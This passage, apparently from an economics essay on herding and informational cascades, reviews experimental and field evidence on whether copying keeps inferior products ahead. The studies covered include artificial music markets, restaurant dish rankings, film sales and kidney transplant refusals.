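If subjects were rational, sequences of 40 would be long enough for an experimenter to easily tell the unbounded example in earlier sections from the bounded one, where no signal is stronger than 3 to 1. In 322 such sequences, all 40 subjects would choose wrongly in only about three with the unbounded example, compared with nearly 50 with the bounded one. Real subjects would blur this difference, since they break herds on weak signals and join them against strong ones. Unbounded signals with thinner tails would be even harder to detect, because 8,760 decisions include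 only about nine signals of a kind that occurs once in a thousand.

A strong signal can correct a wrong herd only if its owner acts on it and later buyers then respond to her choice. March and Ziegelmeyer's results concern the first step. There is little evidence on the second, because both they and Koessler and colleagues hid the better-informed subjects' guesses from everyone else. Goeree and colleagues' subjects could see a cascade break. The next subject followed the break about 57% of the time when her own signal also went against the old cascade, but only about 10% of the time when it supported the old cascade. However, everyone knew that the person who broke the cascade had the same quality of signal as the rest, so nobody had reason to think she was better informed.

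It is also unclear how strong a signal must be before people trust it over a crowd. Someone who counts ten guesses as ten independent signals, each with odds of 2 to 1, arrives at odds of 1,024 to 1. She would ignore even a signal that was right 99% of the time. The strongest signals in these experiments were right 86% of the time, so the results can't show whether people would ignore one that strong.

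## Do inferior products prevail in real markets?

Sales figures alone can't show whether a best-selling product is worse than the one it beat. A researcher also needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on sales, and an estimate of what people would have bought without seeing each other's choices. Field studies can usually show that buyers copy one another, and some can also show that buyers learn something by doing so. Very few can show whether copying kept a worse product ahead. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment with free music.

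### The same songs in eight markets

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. People in a control group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so the same songs competed eight separate times.

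The researchers did this twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the control group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, participants in each world saw them sorted by downloads.

The control group's downloads are the measure of quality, so a worse song is one that fewer people would choose independently. It need not be worse for everyone, as the inferior product is in the model of A and B.

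In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the control group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the control group, so luck played a part in its success. Both effects were stronger when the list was sorted. Better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

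This is clear evidence of copying, but it is less clear that people learned much. If download counts helped visitors find songs they liked, more of their listens should have ended in a download. The totals in Salganik and colleagues' supplement imply that 30% of listens did so with counts and 29% without them in the first experiment, and 40% and 39% in the second.

### A chart turned upside down

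In *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested with 12,207 participants whether false popularity could become real. After a start-up period, they inverted the ranking in two worlds by swapping the download counts of the most and least downloaded songs, the second and the 47th, and so on.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Among the second half of the visitors who saw the inverted ranking, the former top song had 75 downloads in one world, against 74 for the song that had taken its place. In the other world, it had 99 against 58. This recovery is impressive because the song had started at the bottom of a list that people had to scroll through, although in the first world it had only drawn level with the worst song.

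The inversion also reduced the total number of downloads. Visitors presumably tried songs near the top, liked fewer of them and left without knowing they had missed better songs further down.

### Do early mistakes correct themselves?

Inferior products usually lose an early lead, according to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019). A worse option can keep its share of choices only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as that share. Suppose that 15% of people would choose A if they couldn't see anyone else's choice, but that 95% of early choices happened to go to A. If people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, the next person has a 55% chance of choosing A. A's share therefore falls, which makes later people even less likely to choose it.

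Under this rule, A's share always drifts back towards 15% unless people give the crowd all the weight, but the drift can be very slow. When the crowd gets half the weight, B overtakes A once the total number of choices is about five times the number in the false start. When the crowd gets 90%, the total has to reach about 3,900 times that number, so after a false start of 100 sales, A would stay ahead until total sales reached almost 400,000. Rational buyers in a cascade don't follow this rule, because a small majority for A is enough to make them all choose it.

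To see whether the music worlds were correcting themselves, van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both rankings with the control group's. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The last column gives the correlation for a sample of the same size in which people chose independently:

| Order of songs | Earlier half, average of eight worlds | Later half, average of eight worlds | Independent choices, later half |
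|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sorted by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

His conclusion that the correction was nearly complete holds for the worlds with a random order, but not for the sorted worlds, which look more like an ordinary sales chart. In one sorted world, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and a song that wasn't particularly popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that led in all seven other worlds.

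He then ran a longer experiment in which 5,068 people chose between two options in each of seven pairs, which included wallpapers, song fragments and environmental proposals. When people couldn't see others' choices, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option in each pair. Other participants saw false counts that gave this option 93% of earlier choices. About half of the first hundred chose it, but its lead eventually disappeared in all seven pairs.

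False leads were more durable when popularity determined which options people could see. In another condition, each person saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen A, the computer automatically recorded another choice of A. When A's share is 93%, this happens 86% of the time. Under this rule, A's share grows as long as more than half of the people who see both options choose A. If everyone saw both options, more than 93% would have to choose A for its share to grow. The worse option kept its lead in two of the seven cases.

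Participants could look at both wallpapers before choosing, so they had good evidence of what they would like. A buyer choosing between two vacuum cleaners in sealed boxes has much less evidence of their own to weigh against other buyers' choices.

In an earlier field experiment, van de Rijt and others also found copying without much lasting effect. They gave zero, one or four donations to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Projects given four attracted about eight times as many further donations as those given none, but the researchers found no difference in how many reached their funding goals.

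### When buyers must inspect a product first

A good song can fail because nobody takes the time to listen to it. Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman (2012), in *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods*, model a product of high or low quality that people must inspect before they can buy it. Inspection takes time or effort but shows a buyer exactly what the product is worth to her. Before deciding whether to inspect it, she sees how many people have bought it and has a private signal about whether she would like it. She can't tell whether the people who didn't buy it disliked it or never looked.

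A low-quality product can't stay popular in this model. If people kept inspecting it, few would buy, and later buyers would work out from the sales figures that it wasn't worth their time. But a high-quality product can fail, because disappointing early sales may lead people to stop inspecting it before its quality becomes clear.

Suppose that 40% of people who inspect a high-quality vacuum cleaner like it enough to buy it, compared with 10% for a low-quality one. A buyer who likes it gains $100 after paying the price, and the most favourable private signal doubles the odds that she will like it. If inspection costs $25, even a buyer with that signal will not inspect the cleaner once the odds against high quality reach 6 to 1.

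All low-quality products end up at those odds. If the two qualities were equally likely at the start, one high-quality product in six must end up there too, because otherwise 6 to 1 would be the wrong odds. The same reasoning works for other costs, provided that signals vary enough for the odds not to jump past the stopping point:

| Cost of inspection | Odds against high quality at which everyone stops looking | Chance that a high-quality product ends up ignored |
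|---|---|---|
| $20 | 26 to 1 | 4% |
| $25 | 6 to 1 | 17% |
| $30 | 2.9 to 1 | 34% |

This chance depends on the strength of the most favourable private signal, not on the average accuracy of signals. If that signal at least tripled the odds that the product is high-quality, some buyers would always be willing to inspect it at a cost of $25, and a high-quality product would never fail permanently. This doesn't require unbounded signals, because buyers who inspect the product keep supplying new evidence.

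Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that if people could buy without inspecting, low-quality products could stay popular too. Their result therefore applies better to songs and clothes than to vacuum cleaners, whose faults may appear only after months of use.

They tested the model on the music experiment with the sorted list, where people had to listen to a song before downloading it. They measured a song's quality by the share of the control group's listens that led to a download. If the model is right, the last visitors to each world should either listen to a song at a rate that reflects its quality or hardly listen to it at all.

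The listening rates of the last 200 visitors to each world fit this pattern. The best song attracted between 18% and 30% of them in five worlds, but only 2.5% and 3.5% in two others. For songs in the top quarter, the rate was below 4% in a third of cases. In the fitted model, the best song has a 49.7% chance of being ignored in a given world, and the worst song has a 95.6% chance. Being ignored makes little difference to the worst song, since only about 3.6% of visitors would listen to it even in a world where its quality was known. But if the best songs were never ignored, their expected listening rates would rise by up to 16 percentage points.

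Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly, but they ranked songs by total downloads in the control group, which depend partly on how many people a song's title attracts. The songs most likely to fail undeservedly are probably those that listeners enjoy but whose titles don't make people want to try them.

Conformity doesn't seem to explain the results. If people had simply wanted the same music as everyone else, those who listened to a popular song should have been especially likely to download it, but they were slightly less likely to. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that popularity drew in listeners whom the title alone wouldn't have attracted, and who were therefore harder to please. This may also be why download counts did so little to raise the share of listens that ended in a download.

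List position is harder to rule out. In the experiment with a random order, moving a song from last place to first raised an early visitor's chance of listening to it by about seven percentage points, compared with an 8% chance for the average song. The effect fell below five points for the last 200 visitors, who paid more attention to the download counts. But in this experiment, the estimated link between a song's quality and its chance of failure was too imprecise to confirm the model.

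It is also uncertain whether the failures would have lasted. Hendricks and colleagues treat the sorted worlds as settled because the listening rates of visitors 301 to 500 had a correlation of 0.95 with those of later visitors. But the slow recovery that van de Rijt describes is compatible with a correlation that high, and 700 visitors are too few to show where the recovery would have ended.

### What restaurant and cinema customers learn

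*Observational Learning*, by Hongbin Cai, Yuyu Chen and Hanming Fang, reports a field experiment in a chain of Szechuan restaurants in Beijing. (Smith and Sørensen's encyclopedia article has the same title.) In five restaurants, some tables had a plaque listing the five dishes that had sold best there the week before. In four others, some tables had a plaque listing five "sample" dishes, which included the top three sellers but didn't identify them as such. The remaining tables had no plaque. If customers order a dish just because a plaque draws attention to it, both kinds of plaque should raise its sales.

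The popularity ranking clearly increased orders of the top five dishes, but the plaques with sample dishes had no significant effect. At tables without a plaque, about 16% of bills included a given top-five dish. The ranking raised this share by 2.1 percentage points, or about 13%. The increase was 3 points, or about 18%, after using sales from the week before the experiment to adjust for differences between tables. The published version of *Observational Learning* gives a range of 13% to 20%.

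This is good evidence that diners learn from strangers' choices. They had little reason to conform to what other people had eaten a week earlier, and there was modest evidence that infrequent customers, who knew the menu less well, responded more strongly. Customers who saw the ranking also reported enjoying their meals more.

The experiment had no separate measure of the dishes' quality and lasted only eight days. Still, the size of the effect limits how much harm a ranking could do. If a mediocre dish reached the top five by luck, a 20% increase in sales would keep it there only against rivals whose normal sales were less than 20% higher than its own.

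In Enrico Moretti's 2011 study of film sales, customers also seem to respond to quality. He measured how well cinemas expected a film to do by the number of screens they gave it on its opening weekend. Films that opened better than expected then pulled further ahead of those that opened worse than expected. He attributed about 32% of sales of a typical film in the first group to social learning.

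But when the weather caused a surprise in attendance, later audiences didn't respond to it. For a herd to form on a bad film, people would have to follow a crowd that had turned up by accident. Cinema-goers also talk to their friends, so Moretti's estimate combines what people learn from others' choices with what they hear about the film.

### Kidneys that patients refuse

Patients waiting for a transplant may refuse a good kidney because others have refused it. In the United States, each kidney from a deceased donor goes down a queue of compatible patients until one accepts it. A patient who receives an offer knows that everyone ahead of her has refused, but not why. Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, studied 9,384 of these decisions, involving 275 kidneys in Texas. Patients accepted 2.9% of offers, and the patient who accepted a kidney was on average 34th in the queue.

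Zhang first compares 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from a single donor. On average, the 30th patient in line accepted one kidney and the 45th accepted the other. Zhang treats this gap as a first sign of learning, but it is weak evidence because sorting each pair by which kidney was accepted earlier in line guarantees a gap. If every patient had accepted each kidney with a probability of 2.9%, regardless of what others did, the average gap would have been about 34 places instead of 15.

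Stronger evidence comes from a statistical model of each patient's decision that accounts for tissue match, the kidney's time in cold storage and the patient's prospects of a better offer. The model fits best when it assumes that patients think less of a kidney after each refusal. Zhang also considers whether the data leave out bad news that all patients had about a kidney, and finds that this explains their decisions less well.

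In Zhang's simulations, patients would make much better use of kidneys if they knew why earlier patients had refused them. For example, a patient may turn down a sound kidney to wait for a closer match, and those behind her would benefit from knowing that. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments suggesting that employers similarly take gaps in a job applicant's work history as a sign that other employers have rejected the applicant.

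Even a brief wrong herd can do harm here, because hospitals normally discard a kidney that nobody accepts within 48 hours. More than 10% of kidneys from deceased donors were wasted after repeated refusals, despite a severe shortage. But Zhang's sample includes only kidneys that somebody eventually accepted, so it can't show how many good ones were lost.

### What sales data leave open

Outside experiments, people who buy the same thing may simply have similar tastes. When Alan Sorensen allowed for lasting differences between departments in a study of health plans at the University of California, the apparent influence of colleagues became smaller but didn't disappear.

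Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry found that pineapple farmers in Ghana moved their fertiliser use closer to that of farmers they talked to after those farmers had good harvests, and further from it after bad ones. The same farmers showed no such pattern when growing maize and cassava, an established mixture about which they had little to learn, so shared growing conditions are unlikely to explain the result. This is convincing evidence of learning, but the farmers learned from each other's harvests as well as each other's choices, and nothing suggests that they settled on a worse method.

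Software raises the further problem of network effects. Duan, Gu and Whinston (2009), in *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet*, found that downloads rose or fell sharply when a program's download ranking changed. Favourable user reviews made no difference to the most popular program but helped lower-ranked ones. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for network effects and word of mouth.

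They interpret this as evidence of cascades. But a higher place in a list also makes a program easier to notice, as it did for songs, and users of a famous program may already know what its reviews say. Researchers can't observe users' private information, so *Herding and Software Adoption* (Zhao, Tian and Xue, 2020) examines whether people later stop using an app. A user who ignored her own doubts when she installed the app should be more likely to stop using it.

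Even if a study overcomes all these problems, researchers can't restart a real market, such as the sale of two vacuum cleaners, eight times to see whether the same product always wins. Hendricks and colleagues suggest comparing many products instead, such as books or films, with user ratings as the measure of quality. Researchers could then count how often highly rated products sell almost nothing, and whether this happens more often when prices or inspection costs are high. But the ratings would have to come from people who tried the products, so a product that everyone ignored would have hardly any.
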